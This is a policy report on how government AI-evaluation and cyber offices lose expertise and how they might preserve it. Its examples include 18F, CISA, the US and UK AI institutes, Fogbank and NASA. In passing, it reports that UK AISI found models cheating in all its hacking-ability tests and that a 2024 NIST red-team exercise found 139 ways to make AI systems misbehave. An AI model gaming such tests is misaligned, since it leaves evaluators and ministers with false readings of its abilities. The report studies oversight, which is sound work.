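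Heckman (2025) reports in *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE, former staff claim* that in May 2025 a group of 80 former employees filed a joint appeal against their dismissal. Even if they win, the government will struggle to reassemble the same team, because many will have taken other jobs.

The US Digital Service, which President Obama created to modernise government technology, became the base for DOGE in January 2025. The organisation continued, but its main task changed from improving public services to cutting costs. Someone who knows how to repair a benefits website does not necessarily know which contracts to cancel, although supporters of DOGE could argue that both jobs need people who understand government software. New leaders interested in cutting costs also have little reason to preserve what the staff know about improving services.

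DOGE did not last long as a central organisation. In November 2025, the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor, said that it "doesn’t exist" but that its principles remained (*DOGE days are over as Trump disbands Elon Musk’s team*, a republished news story). Some of its people moved elsewhere in government. CDAO's *Kaydee James* page shows that the Pentagon AI office's chief of staff previously held the same job at DOGE. There seems to be no good public account of what happened to the old Digital Service's files and unfinished projects.

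### CISA and the search for what it lost

The best-documented recent case of an American agency losing technical staff is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and essential services such as power and water from attack. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left since Trump returned to office. They include David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warns organisations about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

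Other specialists stayed in government but moved to unrelated work. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Moves Hundreds of Security Staffers to Immigration Crackdown* (2025) describes compulsory transfers of staff who had issued warnings about cyber threats. The administration had prioritized deportations and needed people to carry them out. For CISA, a transfer has much the same effect as a resignation but is easier to reverse.

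CISA's losses matter for AI because the president's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity made the agency partly responsible for setting up classified tests of new models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis by a legal policy institute, says the administration had forced out nearly all the agency's senior career officials and "wiped out decades of in-house expertise". Others can check whether the officials were forced out, and if they were, the inference that expertise was lost is fairly safe. The National Security Agency, which shares the task, largely escaped steep cuts and may make up for some of CISA's weakness.

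The administration has said it will rebuild. CISA's acting director planned to hire about 300 people, which would replace roughly three in ten of those who left. But the White House's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more posts and save more than $700 million. The two plans could be compatible if most of those posts are already empty and the agency wants a smaller staff with different skills, but members of Congress said they were confused. If the earlier estimate that new hires take about a year to become fully productive applies here, someone hired in late 2026 would not be fully productive until late 2027.

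In August 2026, five Democratic members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to examine workforce cuts at CISA. Geller (2026) reports in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* that they complained Congress did not know enough about the changes. In their letter, they asked how CISA had replaced the knowledge it lost, a question few official inquiries into staffing ask. GAO confirmed receiving the request and said it was deciding whether and when to do the work.

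GAO's audit of the Pentagon's civilian workforce took 16 months. At that pace, an audit of CISA that began in autumn 2026 might not finish until early 2028, so findings by December 2026 would be surprisingly quick.

House Democrats proposed another approach on 21 September with the CISA Force Structure Assessment Act. The bill would make the agency review whether it has the people, training and certifications it needs (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). The review would cover its ability to hunt for intruders, respond to attacks, support state governments and handle risks from AI. The bill's sponsors were in the minority party, but members of both parties had expressed concern about the cuts.

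The assessment in the bill would be useful for planning, but it would address a different question from the one in the letter. It would compare CISA's staff with the tasks the agency must perform. It might show that CISA needs ten more specialists in industrial control systems without establishing whether CISA used to have them, what they knew, or whether anyone wrote it down. CISA would also be assessing itself, whereas GAO is independent of it.

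### Speed, notice and somewhere to go

| Case | Notice | Where the work went | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC, 2022 | Nearly six months | The CDAO | The Pentagon expected most staff to stay |
| Defense Digital Service, 2025 | Probably a few weeks, as staff chose to resign | The rest of the CDAO | The tasks, but none of the 14 staff |
| CDAO's new reporting line, 2025 | None | The same office, under a new superior | The remaining staff and programmes |
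| 18F, 2025 | None, apart from Musk's post | No known successor | Public code and guides |
| US Digital Service, 2025 | Unclear | DOGE | Unclear |
| CISA, 2025–26 | Varied, over many months | The same agency | About two-thirds of the staff |

A successor office helped most when staff moved with the work. JAIC and the Defense Digital Service both had the CDAO to take over their tasks, but only JAIC's staff were likely to be there to explain them. 18F closed with no notice and no successor, but it probably left a better public record than the Defense Digital Service because it had routinely published its code before the closure.

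The slow, careful merger of 2022 also took place under easier conditions. Hicks wanted a bigger AI office and had good reason to keep its staff, while the 2025 cuts were meant to shrink the workforce. More notice would have given departing staff time to record what they knew, but the administration still would not have kept experts it did not think it needed.

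## Which losses matter when AI itself changes so fast?

An AI office loses most when it forgets the reasons for its past judgements, how to tell when a model could do better than its test results show, or what it learned from tests it never published. This knowledge stays useful for years, and very few people have it. Losing a set of test questions usually does less harm, because the questions soon become too easy for new models.

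UK AISI measures hacking tasks by how many hours they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds four times out of five, called its "80% time horizon". According to its paper *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizons on its narrower hacking tasks have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if an office wrote tasks eight times longer than current models can manage, models would reach them after three doublings, or about 14 months. Over a 24-month appointment, the horizon would grow about 34-fold. METR (2026) similarly observes that many benchmarks tied to human abilities stop being useful once models get very good.

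### What lasts, and what an office can replace

Nobody has measured how fast each kind of knowledge goes out of date, so the placings in this table are judgements.

| Knowledge | How quickly it dates | How hard it is to replace | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Often within a year or two | Moderately hard | Models outgrow or memorise them, but good question writers are scarce |
| Old scores and transcripts | Slowly, if the office keeps them as a series | Hard, sometimes impossible | They show trends, and developers may have withdrawn the models |
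| Prompts and tools that draw out a model's abilities | Within months | Fairly easy | They transfer poorly, so every team has to find new ones |
| Judgement about whether a model could do better | Slowly | Very hard | People learn it through practice with many models |
| Reasons behind risk thresholds | Slowly | Very hard | The rule is on file, but its authors may never have written down their assumptions |
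| Failed approaches | Unevenly | Easy with a record, expensive without one | A successor can repeat the failure, but an idea that failed on an old model may work on a new one |
| Unpublished or classified results | Findings in a year or two, methods more slowly | Very hard | There may be no outside copy, and newcomers may lack clearance |
| How government works | Slowly, except after a reorganisation | Moderately hard | Other officials can teach it, but it takes time |
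| Contacts at companies | Within a few years | Moderately hard | Company staff move too, but a signed agreement gives a successor somewhere to start |

Discarding old test questions is much less risky for an office than losing the people who write them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that few people combine deep knowledge of a subject, familiarity with how AI fails, and skill in designing tests. By this argument, ten thousand less expert writers could not replace a hundred of the best, because they would mostly write easy and moderately difficult questions, which reveal little about the strongest models.

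Records of failed approaches need to include the date and the name of the model. Recording failures, as the AI Security Institute does, saves colleagues from repeating the work. But *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in a model long after its release. A record of failure without those details could discourage a successor from retrying an idea that deserves another attempt.

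Many of the American office's results are unpublished. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies had not released. CDO Magazine reports that CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

In October 2024, about 40 researchers in an earlier NIST project, separate from CAISI's evaluations, spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that their report never came out and hints that the change of president was the reason. Many of the 139 attacks have probably stopped working by now, but the account of how the group found so many in two days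 would still help anyone planning a similar exercise.

### The case that the loss is overstated

Suppose everyone who tested models at an AI institute in 2024 has since left. The models they studied are mostly out of use, their test questions are too easy, and their best prompts work on systems that nobody worries about any more. An engineer who joins from a leading developer in late 2026 has worked with much newer models and far more computing power, and may have seen failures that no government tester knows about. The institute might well do its job better with recruits like this than with the staff it lost.

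The people who left still work on AI at companies, charities, universities and other parts of government. Some of them have more money and freedom there than a small federal office could offer. If the public cares about safe AI rather than one office's files, it may have lost very little.

Stark adds in his 2024 article that forgetting can be useful. He cites research, mostly on private companies, which found that when old routines remain in use alongside a new method, staff only partially adopt the new method and the two conflict. Leaders can avoid this through "managed unlearning", deliberately discarding knowledge that no longer works. Stark also cites a 1984 proposal that low to moderate turnover improves performance, because new people arrive and weak performers leave, but that too much turnover reduces it. Staff who move around government also take useful knowledge to their next department.

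AI offices may benefit from unlearning the habit of using training compute, the computing power used to train a model, as a rough guide to what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act puts a model in its "systemic risk" tier if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the American executive order that Trump revoked in 2025 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Models now also gain a great deal from computing power used while they work on a task. Officials who built their careers on the training thresholds might be slow to notice that training compute has become a less reliable guide.

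This argument is strong for techniques and rules of thumb but weaker for reasons. An official who knows that training compute was only a stand-in for ability can see when it stops working, while one who knows only the number may keep it or raise it arbitrarily. Stark himself wants agencies to remember their failures as cautionary stories and to keep the explanations for their everyday practices.

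An office can also drop an old assumption without losing the people who held it. The British institute used to cap its hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, and it noted at the time that the cap might make models look weaker than they were. Remembering this weakness helped it find a better method. It later tried much larger budgets, found that the cap had made models look weaker, and changed its practice.

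Outsiders can't test the proposal about moderate turnover on the British and American institutes without figures for how long their staff stay.

### What old scores are good for

A model's score from 2024 is little help in judging the danger from a model in 2026, but a series of old scores shows how fast abilities are growing and how long they take to spread. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used two years of tests to show this. In July 2026 the institute reported that two Chinese models that anyone could download were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute could make that comparison only because it had results for older models and a record of the previous year's gap. The gap helps a minister estimate how long the government has to prepare before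 criminals can download an ability that only a few companies control today.

But a list of scores alone can be misleading. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR result in which, on some tasks, scores depended much more on how testers drew out a model's abilities than on which version of the model they used. If an office's testers became more skilled between two tests, part of the models' apparent progress would come from the testers' skill. The token budget matters too. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found a trend about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

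An office therefore needs to keep the transcripts too. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 of them, which found cases where a model had refused to try or its tools had not worked. Both would count as failures in the scores, although neither shows that the model lacked the ability. Some old passes may also be false, since the institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A new team can check old results against the transcripts, but if it inherits only a spreadsheet of scores, it has to trust them or rerun the tests.

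### What newcomers from companies bring

Recruits from AI companies can replace the knowledge that dates quickly, sometimes immediately. Geoffrey Irving, who came to the British institute from DeepMind, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that within days of arriving he helped get the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. Presumably somebody else at the institute already knew how governments and companies negotiate such a text and whose approval it needed.

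Working at a company does not teach a person how to get a warning to a minister or which results one department may share with another. Craig Martell admitted to a similar gap in his knowledge when he moved from Lyft to the Pentagon's AI office. Newcomers can learn these things, but mostly from colleagues who might be leaving.

Recruits also bring their old employer's assumptions. Irving arrived believing that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". If recruits from companies replaced an institute's whole staff at once, nobody would be left to challenge such views, and the institute would swap one set of old assumptions for another.

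### Where former officials took their knowledge

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, now works for Anthropic, one of the companies the institute tests. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her as the company's head of beneficial deployments. As director, she oversaw the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

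The agreements survived Kelly's departure, and NIST said in 2026 that it had renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. The government can less easily use what she knows about the original negotiations, such as which terms each side resisted. She presumably owes some loyalty to her employer, whose relationship with the US government "remains deeply strained", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Officials may hesitate to ask her, and would have reason to treat her answers with care.

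OpenAI may now benefit more from Paul Christiano's government experience than the institute's testers do, since he no longer takes part in their evaluations. The OpenAI Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, says Christiano's work on safety and standards in government will strengthen the board's oversight. That could make OpenAI's products safer, which would be good for the public.

Rob Reich's knowledge is probably the easiest to reach. He returned to Stanford and in March 2025 gave a public talk about his work at the institute (Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*). A professor can usually speak more freely than a company executive, but as a senior adviser, Reich would know less than the testers about how to run a test.

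Part of the British institute's alignment team left together. Sequent, a non-profit that studies how to keep superhuman AI safe, named Irving and two members of the team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, among its founders. It said more researchers from the team would join them. The team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research fund. Sequent, since renamed Resolution, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it pays well above what non-profits and universities normally offer.

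People who leave as a group can keep developing what they know, so their knowledge may survive better than if they had scattered. Irving also still advises the institute. But Resolution works mainly on theory and small experiments about future systems, so its staff will get little practice testing the latest model for a government. Resolution also has strong views, and its founders chose to stay independent of AI companies partly because "we might need to yell". When 80,000 Hours asked Irving when AI development should slow down, he answered "Now" and added that the right time had already passed. He may be correct, but a minister would have to treat this as advice from someone with a position, as they would advice from a company that wants to release its model.

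The move may also mean fewer people learn the work. In its founding announcement, Sequent said that researchers acquire judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring, and that AI systems' judgement was not yet as good as the best humans'. It also said it did not plan to hire people who still needed much mentoring. If so, the institute lost some of its likely mentors to an organisation that would not train beginners.

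Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, used to test unreleased models at the British institute. He then worked at GovAI, a policy think tank, before becoming a podcast host. His experience may help the public understand AI, but his testing skills will fade without practice. Even a willing former tester can describe only the models that existed before they left. Former staff are therefore most useful for knowledge that stays relevant longer, such as why the office made a decision, and least useful for current techniques.

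### A threshold whose authors have gone

A made-up rule shows how much a new team can work out for itself. Suppose that in 2025 an institute decided to warn ministers once a model's 80% time horizon for hacking reached eight hours, and that both people who wrote the rule have since left. The new team tests a new model with 2.5 million tokens per task, as the old team did, and finds a horizon of two hours. With 50 million tokens, the horizon is 14 hours. These are roughly the horizons that UK AISI estimated for the best models in 2026.

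The files contain the wording of the rule, the tasks, the code, the token cap and the earlier scores. If the old model is still available, the team can repeat an old test to check that its equipment gives the same result. It can also read transcripts to see whether the new model failed because a tool broke. After a few weeks, it can say with some confidence that the model is well below the threshold under the old conditions.

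The team can't tell from these files whether the old conditions were part of the rule. Whoever wrote it may have chosen 2.5 million tokens because they thought a criminal gang could afford no more. In that case the team should work out what the same money buys now. If prices have fallen by 90%, it buys 25 million tokens, and the team needs another test at that budget. But the institute may have set the cap because it was short of money, which has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is, or because models in 2025 stopped improving after about that many tokens and a higher cap seemed pointless. In either of those cases, the team should use the larger budget, and the model has crossed the line.

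A more polished document might not have settled the question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 75% for explaining why its testers' efforts would match those of real attackers. The policy said that testers should consider attackers' resources, but did not spell out its assumptions about those resources. It scored fairly well, but someone who inherited it would face much the same problem as the imaginary team.

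The eight-hour figure is just as hard to interpret. It could be an expert's working day, an estimate of what a gang needs for a serious attack, or a compromise with a department that disliked frequent warnings. It may also be deliberately low, to give ministers time to prepare. If so, a model with a 14-hour horizon means some of that time has already passed.

If the team guesses wrong and keeps the old cap, ministers could get their warning about nine months later than with the larger budget. If horizons go on doubling every 4.7 months, that is how long the best models would take to complete the two doublings they need to reach eight hours under the old cap.

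The team could reasonably stop guessing, report both results, and write a new threshold that states its assumptions. The new threshold may well be better, as Stark's argument would suggest, because the team knows more about current models than the authors did. But if ministers ask whether the danger has grown since 2025 or the institute has changed its measure, the team will need the old scores to answer. The developer may also complain that the institute changed the rules just as its model arrived, and nobody left at the institute can say whether the authors always meant to raise the cap.

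## How can an office's knowledge be preserved?

An office can preserve much of its most valuable knowledge without spending much by recording the reasons for its decisions, teaching each rare skill to a second person and staying in touch with people who leave. Statutes and larger budgets help keep an office open, but experts have often left legally protected offices. Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures in a government AI office. The best evidence comes from hospitals, NASA and the nuclear industry, and from agencies that closed or lost their staff.

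### Putting the office into law

The Commerce Secretary could close the American AI institute without asking Congress, because no statute created it. If Congress wrote the institute into law, a later government would have to pass another law to abolish it. A statute can also list the office's duties and give its director the right to attend certain meetings, so a statute mainly protects routines and working relationships.

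A statute does much less to retain staff. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, has been established in statute since 2018 and still lost almost a third of its workforce. The National AI Initiative Office, also statutory, ran short of staff and money. Congress can also close a statutory office by cutting off its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, though it never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA.

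Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the main bill on the American institute, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026 with four colleagues, one of them a Democrat (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

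Some clauses in the substitute text that the House Science Committee (2026) published before the vote would help the institute keep what it knows. The White House would have to include the institute's director in any meetings between agencies on AI policy. The institute could exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except in countries the law treats as adversaries. The Commerce Department would have to report to Congress every year on gaps in the institute's staffing and suggest how to recruit and keep people. That report could give outsiders their first regular information on whether the institute's experts are staying.

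The bill would give the department three months after it became law to appoint a director, but it sets no deadline for filling later vacancies. It also requires the department to "establish" a centre but does not transfer the existing institute's staff, files or agreements with developers. The department would presumably relabel the institute as the centre, but the law would not require it to.

The main text creates a Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the entry for the table of contents calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both names shorten to CAISI, the abbreviation the office used before it became CAISSI, so searches for that term would work again.

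The bill would not have prevented the halt to publication in June 2026, because it provides only that the director "may" publish evaluations. An earlier draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, would have required the director to publish technical standards and guidelines, but the substitute dropped that duty.

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 269-page text would give the institute $300 million over three years and have it license private auditors to check AI companies. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also lists many more duties for the institute, including work on watermarking, which Nextgov's account of the institute's 2025 remit did not mention. If the law requires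 staff to work on a subject, the office has a reason to keep someone who understands it, even when the subject is out of fashion.

Transformer reports that the draft would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, which could damage the memory the draft is meant to protect. The move might give the institute more authority, but its testers would have new superiors and might lose easy access to NIST's other laboratories. The smaller bill only allows the department to study such a move, and studying it first seems safer.

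Neither measure is close to becoming law. The sponsors released the Great American AI Act in June as a draft for comment, according to FedScoop. Many Democrats objected that it would override state AI laws, which in Transformer's view all but ended its chances in the current Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass it in pieces. One piece, introduced in July, covers audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

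The AI Security and Innovation Act has stalled too. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still showed no action after the committee vote. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

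### Money for more than one year

Multi-year funding protects an office's people and routines. The office can tell a tester considering a job there whether the post will exist in two years, and it can sign longer contracts for computing power.

The American institute has had very little of this security. Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the institute, so the institute had no guaranteed minimum. The closest it has come to longer funding is a $10 million loan spread over two years.

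The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The law would also expire five years after it took effect. If it passed in early 2027, the institute's legal basis would end in early 2032, partway through the last year of authorised funding.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops bills like this one from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

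The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the most detailed estimate of what the government institute needs. It listed the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan and estimated the staff, computing and other costs for each. A limited institute, which could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and a fully equipped one would cost $84 million. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000, including overheads. The last column below uses that figure to show how many people each budget could pay for if the office spent it all on staff.

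| Budget | Amount per year | Most staff it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | 28 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 57 |
| IFP's limited institute | $26 million | 74 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27–28 million | 77–80 |
| IFP's fully equipped institute | $84 million | 240 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 285 |

The president's request appears as a range because IFP puts it at $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $28 million. Either amount would roughly cover the limited institute. But the same slides show the House proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million. If the institute grows while the rest of NIST shrinks, it will have fewer colleagues to borrow when a specialist leaves.

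IFP's estimate may be too low because it assumes that evaluations can run "for many years" before they need major updates, leaving staff free to move on to other work. But new models quickly outgrow the British institute's hacking tasks. An office that budgeted on IFP's assumption might let its test writers go just before it needed them again.

IFP also suggests that, if Congress does nothing, NIST could move money from other programmes and the institute could borrow staff from agencies and universities. IFP itself calls such loans piecemeal, and they bring in people who will leave. Congress could create a NIST Foundation to accept private money for fellowships and partnerships, which might keep former staff connected to the institute. AI companies could be among the donors, so the institute would need firm rules about taking money from the developers it tests.

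Multi-year funding makes an office less democratically accountable, because legislators give up some of their yearly control over it. It can also fail to preserve knowledge, because a later Congress can cancel money that an earlier one approved, and a well-funded office with no experienced testers still has to learn the job.

### Career posts, pay and deputies

Permanent posts preserve tacit knowledge by giving experts more time to use it and pass it on. If 30% of a 40-person team leave each year, about 14 of the original members remain after three years. If better pay and job security cut the rate to 20%, about 20 remain.

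Nobody knows whether higher pay would make staff stay longer. The British institute, which pays unusually well, does not publish how long its staff stay. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the American institute pay some experts up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000, but for no more than 15 people. Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to remove that cap. A Senate bill, S. 3952, has a section on hiring more technical experts on special terms.

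Promotion may matter as well as pay. A British policy official told Allott that civil servants "move on to move up" because they cannot be promoted in their current jobs. An AI office could avoid this by creating senior technical grades, so that its best tester doesn't have to become a manager or leave the team to get a pay rise. The Institute for Government has proposed giving the heads of British departments turnover targets that also count moves within a department. That would discourage managers from filling one team's vacancy with someone from another team.

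Permanent posts usually take longer to fill than temporary ones, and in the United States new recruits to them still start on probation. People who stay for a very long time may also cling to methods that no longer work. A mix of permanent staff and people on two-year contracts is probably better than either alone, provided the contracts end at different times, which costs almost nothing to arrange.

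A deputy who stays when the director changes preserves the office's contacts and the knowledge of why past decisions were made. The evidence consists of individual cases, such as Margaret Palmieri at the Pentagon's AI office and Ted Wackler at the White House science office. The arrangement costs little if the deputy's post already exists. It fails if the deputy leaves during an upheaval, as Palmieri did in August 2025.

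### Fogbank and the limits of records

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on American submarines. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until the late 1980s. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, later decided to refurbish the W76 but could not make the additional Fogbank it needed.

GAO reported in 2009 that this happened because the agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem delayed the programme by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost, an unusually direct measure of what forgotten technical knowledge can cost.

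Better documentation might not have been enough in this case, although people often tell the story as an argument for it. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers rebuilt the production line and followed the historical process as closely as they could, but the product still came out wrong. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect exit interview in 1989 would not have recorded it.

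Regular production would probably have revealed the problem sooner, because someone would have noticed when a cleaner ingredient gave a different result. An AI office can apply this lesson by repeating old tests from time to time. It should also save the whole working environment, including the exact software versions and settings, and not just a description of the method, because nobody can be sure in advance which details will affect the result.

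NASA had a similar experience, although its records were better. Around 2013, engineers at its Marshall Space Flight Center took apart an F-1 engine, the type that launched the Apollo missions to the Moon. The original design documents had survived, but the builders had assembled each engine partly by hand and made small changes that they never wrote down. The engineers had to examine the engine itself to find those changes.

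Sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued more generally in 1995, after interviewing nuclear weapons designers, that designers depend on judgement they gain through practice, and that a country could partly lose the ability to design such weapons if a whole generation stopped practising. Their evidence was mostly designers' accounts of their own work, and designers had an interest in keeping their programmes going. The Fogbank case gives the argument some independent support.

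### Before people leave

In an overlapping handover, the newcomer and the departing expert share a job for a while. This is the most direct way to pass on tacit knowledge, because the newcomer can watch the expert, try the work and be corrected. Based on IFP's figures, a four-week overlap for one tester would cost about $27,000.

The best measurements come from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at the end of every shift. In a study published in 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced a standard handover method, with training, on the children's wards of nine North American hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and handovers took no longer. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. A shift handover is also much simpler than replacing a tester with two years' experience. Still, the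 study is good evidence that people leave out important things when nobody gives them a structure.

A departing expert cannot overlap with a successor if the office cannot hire one until the post is empty, or if the government abolishes the post. The Pentagon's deferred resignations in 2025 often prevented this overlap. An office in this position can still pair the departing expert with a colleague from a neighbouring team.

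Managers first need to know which skills are at risk. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company with nuclear plants, gives each job two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon its holder is likely to retire and one for how hard that person's knowledge would be to replace. It multiplies the scores and treats a product of 20 or more as needing immediate action. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recommended the method to other operators. The method suits workers who retire at a predictable age better than testers who may resign in their twenties, but an AI office could use contract end dates instead.

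A decision log records the reasons for an office's decisions. Software engineers keep similar records, usually a page for each decision that gives its background, the decision itself and the expected consequences. For the imaginary institute's unexplained cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, a useful entry might have read: "We chose this cap because we ran out of computing budget. It does not reflect what attackers can afford. Raise it when we can." At two entries a week and 15 minutes each, the log would take 26 hours a year.

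The main danger is that people will write a log for show and leave out embarrassing reasons, which may be the true ones. The log may also go unread. NASA has kept a database of lessons from its projects since the 1990s, but GAO found in 2002 that managers did not routinely share lessons, and in 2012 NASA's inspector general found that project managers still rarely searched the database or added to it. A log is more likely to be useful if each entry is stored beside the code or rule it explains, where a tester who wants to change the rule will see it.

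Exit interviews are inexpensive, but interviewers usually ask why someone is leaving and whether they liked their manager. To preserve knowledge, it would be better to open an old transcript and ask what the tester noticed in it, because specific material helps people remember things that a general question does not. The interview also works better while the person is still settled in the job, since someone in their last week has other things to do. A recording can also preserve part of what the storytellers in ANZSOG's summary know about old crises.

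Some offices assign particular people to preserve their knowledge. Analysts at Britain's Foreign Office sit in on policy meetings, record what happens and explain the history of an issue to colleagues. Most other departments dropped their historical sections in the 1990s to save money, according to Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. About 2,500 British civil servants, or roughly one in 200, say they belong to the profession that manages government information. At that rate, a 40-person AI office would get a fifth of one person's time, so it would have to pay for more than its share to have someone full-time.

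AI tools may make old files easier to search, though they cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government warned in January 2025 that generative AI can "corrupt as well as resolve issues". Models have become much better since then, and one given the American institute's successive names could find a 2024 memo for someone who searches under the 2026 name.

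Transition briefings help new leaders more than new testers. American law requires agencies to prepare these briefings before a presidential election, and to plan which officials will fill senior posts that become vacant. The American AI institute has lost its directors between elections, when those deadlines do not apply. Briefings also help only if the new leaders' teams attend them. In *The Fifth Risk* (2018), Michael Lewis describes how Energy Department officials prepared to brief Donald Trump's team in 2016, but nobody came the morning after the election.

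### Copies and people outside the office

When an office publishes its test software, other people learn to use it and keep working copies. This helps preserve the office's routines, and new employees may arrive already trained, as happens with the British institute's Inspect program. The public code of the American software team 18F survived the team's sudden closure. Tidying and documenting code for publication takes time, and the office has to withhold anything that would help an attacker or let developers train their models on the test questions.

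Publishing results protects records in a similar way, as the survival of OTA's reports shows. Publishing unfinished thinking may be even more valuable. David Mann, who helped form Britain's Government Digital Service, told Allott that the team blogged about its work, including its mistakes, while doing it. He thinks this is possible only when leaders support it, and worries that the practice has faded since 2016.

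Partner bodies can hold copies of files that an office does not want to make public. The British and American institutes have tested models together, so each already knows some of the other's methods. The staff exchanges in the House bill would add people who have worked in both. But this protection depends on politics, because a government that interrupts a partner's access to new models, as the White House did in September 2026, might also stop its own institute from sharing files.

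Former staff can answer questions that no file covers. A formal agreement with them would be more reliable than the unpaid help that Kathy Melling gave the British health department. Paying five former testers for ten days each a year would cost roughly $75,000 at IFP's rates. Security clearances lapse, however, and the office would also need to check former staff's other interests, since someone who has joined an AI company may have to stay away from the most useful questions, as Paul Christiano did after joining OpenAI's board.

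The US National Security Commission on AI combined several of these measures. Congress created it in 2018 as a temporary body, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October, so its staff had seven months to brief officials and help them act on the report. The report included draft legislation that congressional staff could use without reconstructing what the commission meant. Schmidt then founded a non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the work. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became its head, and several colleagues joined him.

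The commission was unusually easy to close because everyone had known the end date for years and it ran no laboratory whose tests had to continue. Its knowledge went to an organisation that depends heavily on one donor, who invests in AI companies. A testing office could issue its final report early and prepare draft texts, as the commission did, without leaving its knowledge to an organisation funded this way.

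Outsiders can also keep track of what a government removes. Denice Ross, the US chief data scientist under President Biden, now leads the Data Policy Institute at the Federation of American Scientists. FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* (2026) reports that the institute's tracker records dozens of vanished federal datasets and hundreds of data categories that agencies have removed or changed. Ross and Christopher Marcum, formerly of the White House budget office, have also written a guide to the kinds of data the government holds. A tracker like this preserves the knowledge that the data existed, which people need before they can ask for it. It cannot bring back the people who collected the data, a loss Ross thinks may be the hardest to repair.

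### When the work is secret

Secrecy makes knowledge harder to preserve because the surest way to keep knowledge is to share it with more people. At 30% yearly turnover, a classified method known to only one person has a 30% chance of being lost each year, compared with 2.7% if three people know it. An office should therefore clear at least three people to learn any method it must keep, and accept the slightly higher risk of a leak.

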